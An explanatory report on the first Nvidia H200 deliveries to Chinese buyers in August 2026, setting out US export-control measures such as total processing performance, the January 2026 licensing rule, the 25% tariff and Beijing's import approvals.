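# The first Nvidia H200 chips to reach mainland China in August 2026

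## The H200 and the controls on its sale to China, 2022 to November 2025

In the weeks before 18 August 2026, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, each received about 10,000 H200 processors from the American chip designer Nvidia. The H200 is a data-centre chip for artificial intelligence, and these were the first sizeable deliveries to Chinese buyers since Washington agreed in December 2025 to allow the sale. The *Financial Times* first reported the deliveries, citing two people with knowledge of the matter. Reuters, in a summary carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, said it could not immediately verify the report. Washington had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000 chips, according to the *Financial Times*, or 75,000, according to earlier reports. Beijing wanted the companies to keep most of the chips they were allowed to buy outside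 mainland China, and told them they could put the chips in Hong Kong. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* described 20,000 chips as "not much of a market".

Both governments had reasons to limit the trade. Washington worried about how China might use fast American chips, and Beijing worried that the chips might hurt Chinese chipmakers. This section outlines what the H200 does, how American law measures it, and what happened to the weaker chip that Nvidia sold in China before it.

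### What the chip does

The model behind a chatbot is a very long list of numbers, called weights. To produce an answer, a computer multiplies the user's input by those weights and adds up the results, billions of times over. An AI accelerator suits this job because it can do a great many of these calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few at a time, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Nvidia started out making graphics chips for video games on PCs. It turned towards AI after 2012, when researchers at the University of Toronto used its hardware to build AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise what is in a photograph.

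Accelerators are used for training and inference. Training builds a model from data by repeatedly running examples through it, measuring the error and adjusting the weights slightly, often on thousands of chips for weeks. Inference is running the finished model for users. Training is harder for a newcomer's chip because so many processors have to work together without interruption. According to *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments* (Goel, 2026), Chinese companies increasingly use domestic chips for inference, but most still rely on Nvidia for training.

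An accelerator's usefulness depends on its memory as well as its arithmetic speed, because the chip has to fetch a model's weights from memory before it can calculate with them. Accelerators therefore carry high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. Its capacity, in gigabytes, limits how large a model fits on one chip, and its bandwidth, in terabytes per second, limits how fast the chip can read the weights.

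A model with 70 billion weights, each stored in 8 bits (one byte), fills 70 gigabytes. A chatbot running on this model writes its answer one word or word-fragment at a time, and the chip reads all the weights for each fragment. The H200's memory moves 4.8 terabytes per second, so each pass takes about 15 milliseconds and a single user can get at most about 68 fragments per second. The H100, an earlier Nvidia chip of the same generation, does arithmetic at the same speed, but its memory moves only 3.35 terabytes per second, which limits it to about 48 fragments per second.

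The H200's larger memory adds a further gain. The same model leaves 10 gigabytes free on an H100, which holds 80, and 71 gigabytes free on an H200, which holds 141. The chip uses the spare memory to keep track of each conversation, so an H200 can serve more users in one pass through the weights. Nvidia advertises inference on Llama 2 70B, a model of the same size, as 1.9 times faster than on the H100. Bandwidth alone would make it 1.4 times faster. Most of the remaining gain comes from handling more requests at once, since Nvidia's small print shows that it ran 32 at a time on the H200 and 8 on the H100. The 1.9 figure is therefore fair for a busy service with many users, but it overstates the gain for anyone running a single request.

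The table compares the H200 with the H100. The H200 figures come from Nvidia and from Lenovo Press, the technical publisher of the server maker Lenovo, and the H100 figures come from an Nvidia data sheet. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second, for calculations done without shortcuts, which are explained below.

| | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 80 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |
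| Speed at 16 bits | about 990 | about 990 |
| Speed at 8 bits | about 1,979 | about 1,979 |
| Maximum power | 700 W | 700 W |

Nvidia sells the H200 for servers that hold four or eight chips, so 10,000 chips would fill 1,250 of the eight-chip servers. At full load, the chips alone would draw 7 megawatts.

The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation. The next generation, Blackwell, remained closed to Chinese buyers throughout. Goel writes that by August 2026 the H200 was at least two generations behind the best chips Nvidia was selling elsewhere.

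### How American law measures a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, needs a test that an exporter can apply to any chip from any maker. Its main one is total processing performance, or TPP. The definition appears in the technical notes to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

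TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, summed over all the processing units on the chip.

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, at which the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third (D = A × B + C). The factor of 2 reflects the industry's convention of counting that calculation as two operations, so in practice 2 × MacTOPS is the speed printed on the data sheet. Bit length is the size in bits of the largest input to the multiplication.

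The score multiplies speed by bit length because a chip typically runs half as fast when the numbers are twice as long, so a rule based on speed alone would give a different result for each format. In an example from BIS, a chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip's formats give different scores, the exporter must use the highest.

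For the H200 the sum at 8 bits is

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

and at 16 bits it is 990 × 16 = 15,840, the same result apart from rounding.

Nvidia's own page lists the H200's speed as 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique that doubles the advertised speed by skipping multiplications by zero when the zeros fall in a regular pattern. If a chip can work both with and without sparsity, a BIS note requires exporters to use only the speed for dense calculations, in which nothing is skipped. An exporter who overlooked the note and put Nvidia's figure into the formula would get 31,664 for the H200, twice the legal value.

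The 2023 rule set its main threshold at a TPP of 4,800, and the H200 scores more than three times that. Its predecessor, the H100, has the same TPP because the formula doesn't include memory. The H200's memory upgrade nearly doubled Nvidia's advertised speed on Llama 2 70B without raising its TPP, so TPP is a rather poor guide to a chip's value for buyers who mainly care about inference.

Nvidia made a weaker chip, the H20, for China. Goel describes the H200 as about six times as powerful. If that refers to arithmetic speed, the H20's TPP is about 2,500, roughly half the threshold.

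BIS also uses a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres. It added this measure because buyers could otherwise wire together many small chips that each had a low TPP but were fast for their size. One band in the 2023 rule covers data-centre chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 and 500 square millimetres of logic circuits has a density of exactly 3.2, so it falls under the rule even though its TPP is only a third of 4,800. Designers who wanted to sell to China therefore had to limit a chip's performance relative to its size as well as its total performance.

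### From the first controls to the H20

The controls date from 7 October 2022, under President Biden. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) placed new restrictions on exports to China of advanced computing chips, computers containing them and certain items intended for supercomputers there. BIS gave a military reason, citing China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian technology supports defence modernisation. A year later, it added that AI models trained on advanced chips could help to design weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems.

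That later explanation accompanied tighter rules, which took effect on 17 November 2023. Besides adopting the simpler performance tests described above, BIS extended the licence requirement to many more countries to stop chips from being routed through them to China. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China now needed a US export licence for these chips even if it planned to install them in another country. BIS said that Chinese firms might otherwise set up data centres abroad and train their models there. Applications for China faced a presumption of denial, meaning that BIS would refuse them unless the applicant could show good cause for an exception.

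The published comments on the 2022 rule contain much of the argument that returned in 2026. One member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that if American products left the market, foreign ones, some of them Chinese, would replace them. BIS did not dispute the prediction. It answered that it shared the concern about putting American products at a disadvantage and intended to keep the controls as focused as possible.

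Nvidia responded by making less powerful chips that met the limits. The H20 was the most advanced chip it could legally sell in China under the 2023 rule. In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China, and AMD accepted the same terms for a comparable chip, the MI308. The Next Web treats this as the precedent for the 25% that President Trump asked for on the H200 four months later.

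The arrangement was unusual because it gave the US government a financial interest in sales of a product it was also restricting. The money depended on Chinese orders, but in the same month Chinese regulators issued guidance steering state-backed organisations and infrastructure projects away from the H20. Widespread cancellations followed, according to Tom's Hardware, a technology news site.

Two explanations fit the events of August 2025. Beijing may have objected only to the H20, which was slow by the standards of 2025 and which Nvidia had deliberately weakened. A government might reasonably tell its agencies to stop buying such a chip, and a better one would then have been more welcome. Or Beijing may have wanted to reserve the market for its own chipmakers, in which case a better American chip was a greater threat. The H200 was far stronger than the H20, so China's response to it would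 show which explanation was right.

The chance to ease the controls came at the end of October 2025, when Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea. According to ABC News, Trump said afterwards that they had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips, but not Blackwell chips. The H200 was still subject to the presumption of denial at the end of November, but Washington changed its position in December.

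### Two permissions

From then on, a legal delivery to the mainland required two approvals. Nvidia or one of its partners needed a US export licence from BIS naming the buyer. The buyer needed Chinese import approval, which according to press reports came from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency. TRT World, the Turkish broadcaster, noted in January 2026 that the Chinese authorities would ultimately decide whether the chips came in.

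In August 2026 Lenovo, which sells servers containing Nvidia chips, told Chinese customers that they could resume placing orders for products with the H200, but Goel reports that each purchase would still have required its own approval from the NDRC.

The American and Chinese reviews of H200 sales have both been called "case-by-case", but the similarity is mostly in the wording. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for the H200 with "case-by-case" review, a term of art for how favourably officials will look at an application. The conditions an exporter must meet are published, so a refusal could be checked against them. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, uses the phrase for Beijing's process. Companies and reporters could see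 that some requests to Beijing succeeded and others did not, but they could only guess why. When the first approvals came through in January 2026, TRT World reported that it was unclear what criteria Beijing was using or how many more companies would qualify.

The two governments also had different concerns, so an application could satisfy one without addressing what worried the other. BIS wanted to know who would use the chips, whether a military user might get them, and whether American customers would have to wait longer for theirs. As far as outsiders could tell, the NDRC was concerned with how many foreign chips China could import without depriving its own chip industry of customers.

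### Hong Kong's double status

Hong Kong has been part of China since 1997, but it runs its own customs, so goods delivered there face mainland import controls only if someone sends them on to the mainland. Beijing could therefore let a company take delivery of H200s in Hong Kong and still say it was protecting the mainland market.

American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China. The January 2026 rule names China and Macau as the destinations open to case-by-case review, and China includes Hong Kong. A chip shipped to Hong Kong therefore needs the same US export licence as one shipped to Beijing. Even if Hong Kong were treated separately, ByteDance and Tencent would still need a licence to receive chips there, because since 2023 the requirement has applied to Chinese companies wherever they operate.

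A separate status for Hong Kong would have made things worse for the buyers, because the Bureau of Industry and Security kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies that wanted these chips in third countries. Under the January rule, a licence for an H200 in a Tencent data centre in Singapore would probably have been refused, while one for a Tencent data centre in Hong Kong could be considered. Hong Kong was unusually useful to the buyers because the American rule counted it as part of China and the Chinese rule counted it as outside the mainland.

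Because of Hong Kong's double status, the US counts a shipment there as an export to China, even though it may never appear in the mainland's import figures. When Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary of commerce for industry and security, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that "very few" H200s had been shipped, he was speaking of China and Hong Kong together (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). A larger US total later in the year could therefore mean that chips had reached the mainland, or only that they were accumulating in Hong Kong.

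## December 2025 to January 2026: Washington allows the sale on conditions

After meeting Xi in South Korea on 30 October 2025, Trump said he had told Xi that Nvidia's sales were a matter between Beijing and the company, with Washington as "sort of the arbitrator or the referee", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Despite expectations, Trump did not discuss Nvidia’s Blackwell chip with Xi* (2025). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said that week that the company had not applied for licences to send its newest chips to China, because Beijing had made it clear that it did not want Nvidia there.

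On 8 December Trump announced on Truth Social that Nvidia could ship the H200 to "approved customers" in China. In the post, quoted by DW, he wrote that Xi had "responded positively" and that 25% would go to the United States. The permission did not cover Blackwell or its successor, Rubin, according to an AFP report on TechCentral.ie. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) describes weeks of deliberation with advisers beforehand. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, would not directly confirm the arrangement and spoke in general terms about mutual benefit.

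The post didn't specify what the 25% was a percentage of, and it didn't change any regulations. The H200 stayed under the presumption of denial for another five weeks, until BIS issued a rule on 13 January 2026 that took effect two days later.

The administration defended the change on national security grounds. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler argued that export controls should change as technology does and that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The rule cites the security benefits of American leadership in AI.

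### Which chips qualify

To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM is the common type of memory chip, and high-bandwidth memory is one form of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security counts all traffic between a processor and its memory chips, inside or outside the package, so a designer can't get under the limit by moving the memory. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,840 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, roughly three quarters of each limit.

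BIS seems to have set the TPP limit above the H200's level to include AMD's MI325X. It names the MI325X alongside the H200 as an example of a qualifying chip, and the tariff that followed a day later has a separate range for chips with a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, which presumably describes the MI325X. If so, BIS drew its limits around two existing products, and the 21,000 figure is weak evidence of how much computing power Washington considers dangerous in Chinese hands.

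A third requirement is that the chip was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Nvidia had responded to earlier controls by designing weaker chips that complied with them, and this condition prevents it from doing so again, for example with a reduced Blackwell chip just under the new limits.

### How many chips, and at whose expense

BIS limited China's volume by tying it to American sales. The TPP of all the chips of one model exported to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the TPP of the same model shipped to customers in the United States for use there. Because every H200 has the same TPP, it cancels out:

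chips to China × 15,840 ≤ 0.5 × chips to US customers × 15,840

chips to China ≤ 0.5 × chips to US customers

Nvidia can ship China up to half as many H200s as it has shipped to American customers, so one million American shipments would allow 500,000 to China. The American count runs from the chip's first commercial shipment to the date of the licence application, so years of past sales count, including those made before Nvidia was allowed to sell any H200s to China. A chip that Nvidia sold only in China would have a limit of zero.

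The rule's wording leaves unclear whether the limit applies to all licences combined or to each one separately. In its introduction to the rule, BIS describes the limit as applying to total shipments of the product to China and Macau, which favours the stricter, combined reading. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, treats the limit as covering the chips exported "under the license". With a limit of 500,000, six licences for 100,000 chips each would all pass if BIS checked them separately, but together they would exceed the limit by 100,000. Outsiders can't easily check compliance under either reading, because applicants give the American sales figures to BIS and the rule doesn't provide for publishing them.

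The exporter must also show that American customers won't have to wait. This condition is broader than it first appears, because it protects orders for any of the exporter's advanced chips, and not only for the model going to China. Nvidia may not fill a Chinese H200 order if doing so would delay an American order for Blackwell chips beyond the normal lead time. It must certify, too, that the Chinese order won't take up foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. (A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs.)

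This is probably the hardest condition to prove, since it concerns what a factory would have made without the Chinese order. It also mattered in practice, because Nvidia (2026) reported supply constraints while shipping its Blackwell and Rubin systems in its report for the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026. Nvidia therefore has to argue that the H200s it sends to China use factory time and parts that its American customers don't need.

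### The buyer and the buyer's customers

The chips may not go to military or military-intelligence users, or be used for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons work. No party to the sale may be under certain financial sanctions or on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of restricted foreign organisations. The exporter must also describe how the buyer will physically secure the chips.

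Most of the remaining conditions deal with remote access. Cloud companies rent out chips over the network, so a military laboratory could use an H200 without taking delivery of one. BIS therefore extended the prohibitions to remote users. It also required the exporter to obtain a description of the buyer's "know your customer" procedures, which are the checks the buyer runs on people who rent its chips. The exporter must also list any intended cloud customers that are in, or have a parent company in, China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba or Venezuela.

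That list might be short for an American cloud company, but it could include nearly every customer of a Chinese one. It covers only "intended" users at the time of the application, and the exporter relies on the buyer for the information, so the condition's effectiveness depends on the buyer's honesty and BIS's ability to check. BIS wrote that it would routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant parts of the certification by whatever methods it considered appropriate, but it did not specify how it would do this inside a Chinese data centre.

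Another condition covers models trained on the chips. A buyer or end user that offers cloud services may not transfer the weights of such a model to any end user not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS authorises it. Read literally, this would stop a Chinese cloud company from publishing the weights of a model it had trained on H200s, because anyone can download published weights. The rule contains no exception for open models. It is hard to see how BIS would enforce the condition against a company that trained one model on a mixture of H200s and other chips.

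### Testing in the United States

Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and external connection speed are no higher than the exporter declared. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason, which suspends case-by-case review for each exporter using it until that exporter names a replacement.

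In December, officials spoke of a "security review", and the January press release mentions testing of "performance and security". But the duties BIS lists for the laboratory all concern performance. Testing would reveal a chip faster than its paperwork states, but the listed duties don't include checking for tampering or for a way to locate the chip later.

The laboratory also does not have to test every chip; it can choose a representative sample from each batch. But every chip has to travel to the United States, because the new policy covers only exports from there. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips sent to China from other countries, so an identical H200 flown straight from Taiwan to Shanghai would almost certainly not get a licence. For verification alone, Nvidia could have sent a few chips from each batch to the laboratory and the rest directly to the customer, although a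 laboratory is arguably harder to fool when it picks its sample from the actual shipment. Sending every chip through the United States also solved a problem with the 25%.

### Why the 25% is a tariff

The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its main powers, also forbids charging a fee in connection with an export licence application. A direct 25% charge on sales to China would have conflicted with both. Import tariffs have a stronger legal basis, because Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security, and the Supreme Court has accepted that this power includes duties.

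The government could charge an import tariff, though, only if the chips entered the United States. TSMC, the contract manufacturer that makes Nvidia's processors, produces the H200 in Taiwan. Chips for Chinese buyers would not normally pass through the United States, but the testing requirement meant they had to. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, summarised a *Wall Street Journal* report in which unnamed sources said that this route would allow officials to classify the charge as an import tariff.

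Trump imposed the tariff on 14 January 2026 in the White House proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). It defines the taxable chips by two narrow ranges of TPP and memory bandwidth. The table compares these ranges with BIS's limits and the two Nvidia chips from the previous section.

| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
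|---|---|---|
| Limit for case-by-case review | below 21,000 | below 6,500 |
| First tariff range | 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 |
| Second tariff range | 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 |
| H200 | about 15,840 | 4,800 |
| H100 | about 15,840 | 3,350 |

The H200 falls inside the first range. The older H100 has the same TPP, but its memory is too slow for the range, so it would meet the technical limits for a licence without being subject to the tariff. This looks like an unintended result of writing the rule around particular products, and it would matter only if Chinese buyers wanted the H100 instead.

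The proclamation also exempts most chips for American use, covering imports for large US data centres, repairs, research, startups, consumer and industrial products, and the public sector. A data centre qualifies as large only if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, finds it unclear whether the tariff will apply to any chips for domestic use.

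That uncertainty is central to the legal dispute. The government justifies the tariff by saying that the United States depends too heavily on foreign chips and should make more of its own. Taxing chips that are imported only to be re-exported does little to reduce that dependence. The law allows tariffs as a way to adjust imports, but the Congressional Research Service suggests that the government may be arranging imports so that it can tax them. Defenders can answer that the tariff may apply to some chips for American use, and that Nvidia could avoid it on Chinese orders by manufacturing in the United States. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the arrangement plainly illegal.

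The critics seem to have the stronger argument about purpose, but a court may never rule on it. Nvidia is the obvious plaintiff, but if it won, the government might simply stop granting licences. Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware in January 2026, but they asked for access to its records and did not try to overturn the arrangement.

### One chip on its way to China

In a hypothetical example, Nvidia sells one H200 to a Chinese buyer for an assumed $30,000 and declares the same value to US customs.

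TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, and it then travels to the United States. When it enters the country the tariff falls due:

0.25 × $30,000 = $7,500

The laboratory tests a sample from the batch and certifies the results, and the exporter passes the certificate to BIS. The chip can then leave for China under its US export licence. Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they later export, a refund known as drawback, but the proclamation bars this, so the US Treasury keeps the $7,500.

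The tariff on an order of 10,000 chips would be $75 million. To keep the full $30,000 per chip, Nvidia would have to charge $40,000, a third more, because a quarter of the price would go to the tariff. But Nvidia reported in its filing for the July quarter that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to customers.

The share of Nvidia's Chinese revenue that the government collects also depends on the chips' declared value. The proclamation takes 25% of a chip's value at the American border, while Trump's announcement sounded like 25% of Nvidia's revenue from China. If Nvidia could properly declare $20,000 for a chip that it later sold for $30,000, the tariff would be $5,000, or about 17% of the sale price.

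Nvidia owes the tariff when the chip enters the United States, before it reaches China, so Nvidia could pay the duty without making the sale if Beijing then refused to let the chip in. But the tariff had a firmer legal basis than the 15% share of H20 sales from the previous August. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, pointed out at the time that the government had published no regulation for that share.

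### What a licence was worth

The H200 still needed a US export licence after 15 January. Some lawyers had described the previous policy, a presumption of denial, as effectively a ban. Under the new rule, an exporter that meets all the conditions gets a case-by-case review, in which BIS and the other agencies involved weigh the application on its own facts, but approval is not guaranteed. An application with neither the required certification nor a commitment to supply it before export still faces the presumption of denial. BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year.

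Covington notes that transfers of the chips within China remain under the presumption of denial, so a company that received more H200s under its licence than it needed could not simply sell the surplus to another Chinese company.

A licence did not guarantee a sale. Reuters reported in May 2026 that Washington had cleared about 10 Chinese companies to buy the H200, but Shepardson and Freifeld of the same agency reported that hardly any chips had shipped by mid-July. The reason was already visible in January, when Beijing reportedly told several companies that it would approve H200 imports only in special cases, such as for universities and research institutes, according to Covington. That was the same week that BIS issued its rule. Covington warned that Chinese regulators might block many exports that American regulators allowed.

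Nvidia received its first H200 licence in February 2026, for sales of small amounts to specific customers. The company said in its annual report that it had earned nothing from the programme so far and did not know whether China would let any of the chips in.

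## January to mid-July 2026: chips licensed by Washington and held back by Beijing

Nvidia began arranging deliveries before either government had approved one. On 19 December 2025, eleven days after Trump's announcement, the company applied to BIS to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). By 24 December it had told Chinese customers it aimed to ship the first chips before the Lunar New Year in mid-February. A Reuters report based on three unnamed people, reprinted by LexisNexis as *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February*, puts that first batch at 5,000 to 10,000 modules, or 40,000 to 80,000 chips. Nvidia planned to take them from existing stock and to open orders for newly made chips in the second quarter of 2026. One of the three people warned that the plan depended on government approval. In mid-July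 2026, a senior American official still called the number shipped "trivial".

In December Reuters put Chinese orders at more than two million H200s, far beyond Nvidia's inventory. A first batch of 80,000 would have filled about 4% of those orders. The American volume limit also meant that Nvidia could send China two million H200s only if it had shipped four million to customers in the United States.

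The two million figure probably overstates what the companies would have bought. Buyers who expect rationing have a reason to ask for more than they need. Huang said a month later that Nvidia had received no formal orders from China, so the reported orders may have been requests without a binding contract. The companies did want the chips, though. Tom's Hardware's *China expected to approve H200 imports in early 2026, report claims* summarises Bloomberg reporting from early January that Alibaba and ByteDance were each ready to order more than 200,000 chips if Beijing agreed.

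### The customs block

Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected Beijing to agree, at least for commercial users. They said Beijing would bar the military, sensitive government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned companies from using the chips on security grounds, and might require buyers to take some Chinese chips too.

Chinese customs authorities told import agents in January that H200s could not enter the country, Reuters reported. The Next Web dates the block to about two weeks before the end of the month, which puts it close to 13 January, when BIS issued its rule. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, had already said that China was "rejecting" the H200, according to a note in Roy's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026).

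Beijing's first known response to a much stronger chip was to stop it at the border. This suggests that Beijing had turned against the H20 to reserve the market for Chinese chipmakers, and not only because the H20 was slow. Beijing didn't hold this position for long.

### An approval without deliveries

On 28 January Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had approval to buy more than 400,000 H200s between them, and that other companies were queuing for later rounds. Reuters cited unnamed people, one of whom said that officials had given the approvals during Huang's visit to China that week. The industry and commerce ministries and the three companies did not respond to Reuters before publication.

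A fuller version of the report, The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidias H200*, cites four people for the approvals and makes them look much less firm. Beijing had attached conditions but was still deciding what they would be. A fifth person said that the terms were too restrictive and that customers were not yet turning their approvals into purchase orders. These two statements are slightly hard to reconcile, since the terms were not yet final, but perhaps the companies had seen drafts.

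Huang, by then in Taiwan, said that Nvidia had received no formal orders and that the Chinese government might still be deciding on the licence details. He therefore thought the reports were untrue, according to *China has finally released the first batch of hundreds of thousands*, an article on the Taiwanese technology site mashdigi. Reuters' fifth source also said that no purchase orders had followed, so the two accounts differed mostly on whether a permission with unsettled conditions counts as an approval.

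Buyers could not place firm orders until Beijing had settled its conditions and the buyers had accepted them. Nvidia also did not yet hold any US licence for the H200.

One condition under discussion would have required companies to buy a set ratio of Chinese-made chips with each H200 purchase, though Reuters gave no figure. If the ratio had been one to one, a company buying 75,000 H200s would also have needed the money, electricity and engineers for 75,000 domestic chips. Officials had also told technology companies to buy foreign chips only when necessary, so companies had to guess how large an order they could justify.

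The tariff gave Nvidia a reason not to ship before it knew whether China would let the chips in. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, the duty on 40,000 H200s would have been $300 million, with no refund if China refused them.

### Washington's part in the delay

The January reports described Beijing's hesitation as the main barrier to shipments, but the American side was not ready either. On 10 February the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told a hearing that his department had worked out very detailed licence terms with the State Department, and that Nvidia "must live with" them. Asked whether he trusted the Chinese to respect the limits on the chips' use, he deferred to Trump (BNN Bloomberg, *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China*, 2026). The next day, Lahiri (2026) noted in *Lutnick Signals No Wiggle Room For Nvidia On China Chip Controls* that Nvidia had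 reportedly not agreed to proposed conditions meant to keep the chips from China's military.

Nvidia's Lunar New Year target passed without a delivery. On 24 February David Peters, the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export enforcement, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). A day later Nvidia disclosed its first licence, which covered a small number of H200s. The company left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its revenue forecast for the next quarter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026).

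Nvidia could not legally deliver an H200 to a Chinese buyer until it had that licence, whatever Beijing decided. The lack of a US licence is therefore enough to explain why no deliveries took place in roughly the first two months of the year. Beijing's role is easier to see from March, when US licences became more plentiful.

### Huang in March, Lutnick in April

On 17 March Huang told a press conference in San Jose, California, that Nvidia had licences for "many customers in China" and had received purchase orders from many companies. In January he had said there were none. Nvidia was also restarting production of the chip for Chinese buyers, around the time its December plan had called for new capacity.

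Reports differ on what Huang said about Beijing. Reuters' *China Grants Approval to Purchase Nvidia H200 GPUs* (2026) cites one unnamed person for the statement that Chinese authorities had approved purchases by multiple companies. Huang, as quoted there, doesn't specify which government's licences he meant. Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, later wrote that Huang had told reporters Nvidia had the necessary approvals from both governments.

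Lutnick gave a different account five weeks later, at a Senate hearing on 22 April. When Coons asked whether Nvidia had exported any H200s to China, Lutnick said it had not. He understood that Chinese cloud companies wanted the chips, but said the central government had not let them buy because it was "trying to keep their investment focused on their own domestic industry", according to the Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn’t sending China ‘best chips’ despite Chinese demand*.

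Senator Chris Coons thought the two men contradicted each other. In a letter of 5 May, published in *Senator Coons investigates Commerce Secretary Lutnick’s statements on Nvidia H200 chip exports* (2026), he gave Lutnick a week to say how many H200s the Commerce Department had licensed, how many more it planned to license and how many had shipped by 30 April.

Huang's purchase orders and Lutnick's figure of zero are compatible, because Nvidia can hold orders for chips it has not yet delivered. Their accounts of Beijing's position are harder to reconcile. Beijing may have changed its mind between March and April, but more likely it had approved the companies as buyers in principle and was withholding permission for individual purchases. It had handled the January clearance in much the same way, and the NDRC still had to approve each purchase separately in August.

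### How good is the evidence about Beijing's motive?

Lutnick's testimony is the strongest on-the-record statement from this period about why China was refusing the chips, but he was a U.S. official and had an interest in the answer. Senators were pressing him about a sale his own department had licensed, and it helped him to say that Beijing had stopped it.

No Chinese official gave a comparable explanation in the reporting on these months. The industry ministry did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Nvidia's shipping plan in December, and it did not comment in January either. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, said in an interview that imports of advanced chips could ease the pressure of demand on AI research, according to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. Wei was not speaking for the government, but his association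 represents the industry that import limits would protect.

The remaining evidence comes from unnamed sources, and some of it supports Lutnick. Reuters reported that Chinese officials held emergency meetings on the H200 in early December, where one proposal was to require H200 buyers to buy domestic chips as well. This would not improve security, because the buyers would still be running American hardware. It makes sense only as a way to find customers for Chinese chipmakers, which Beijing's industrial policy was already supporting.

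Security probably mattered as well. The expected ban on use by state bodies suggests this, and TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) cites Beijing's security concerns as a reason for the delay. But concern about state computers doesn't explain why ByteDance or Tencent would have to wait.

Lutnick's account also left out Washington's part in the delay. The Standard's report on his April testimony cited Reuters' sources, who blamed disagreements in both countries over the terms of sale. Bloomberg had described a "bureaucratic bottleneck" in Washington that was holding up Trump's push to export AI chips.

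### The May licences

On 14 May Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had cleared about 10 Chinese companies to buy the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com. The licences capped each company at 75,000 chips, which it could order from Nvidia itself or from a middleman like Foxconn or Lenovo, according to Trivium China's *US approves Chinese firms to buy Nvidia H200s* (2026). Bloomberg had reported the same cap in March. Three people briefed on the licences said Nvidia had not delivered any chips.

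On 19 November the House Foreign Affairs Committee published a BIS summary that confirmed much of this. The summary is dated 11 May, three days before the Reuters report, and covers applications since December 2025 to sell the H200 and AMD's MI325X to China. Companies had asked to sell 3,444,160 chips, and BIS had approved 879,868, about a quarter. The summary marked the approvals "Approved, not shipped".

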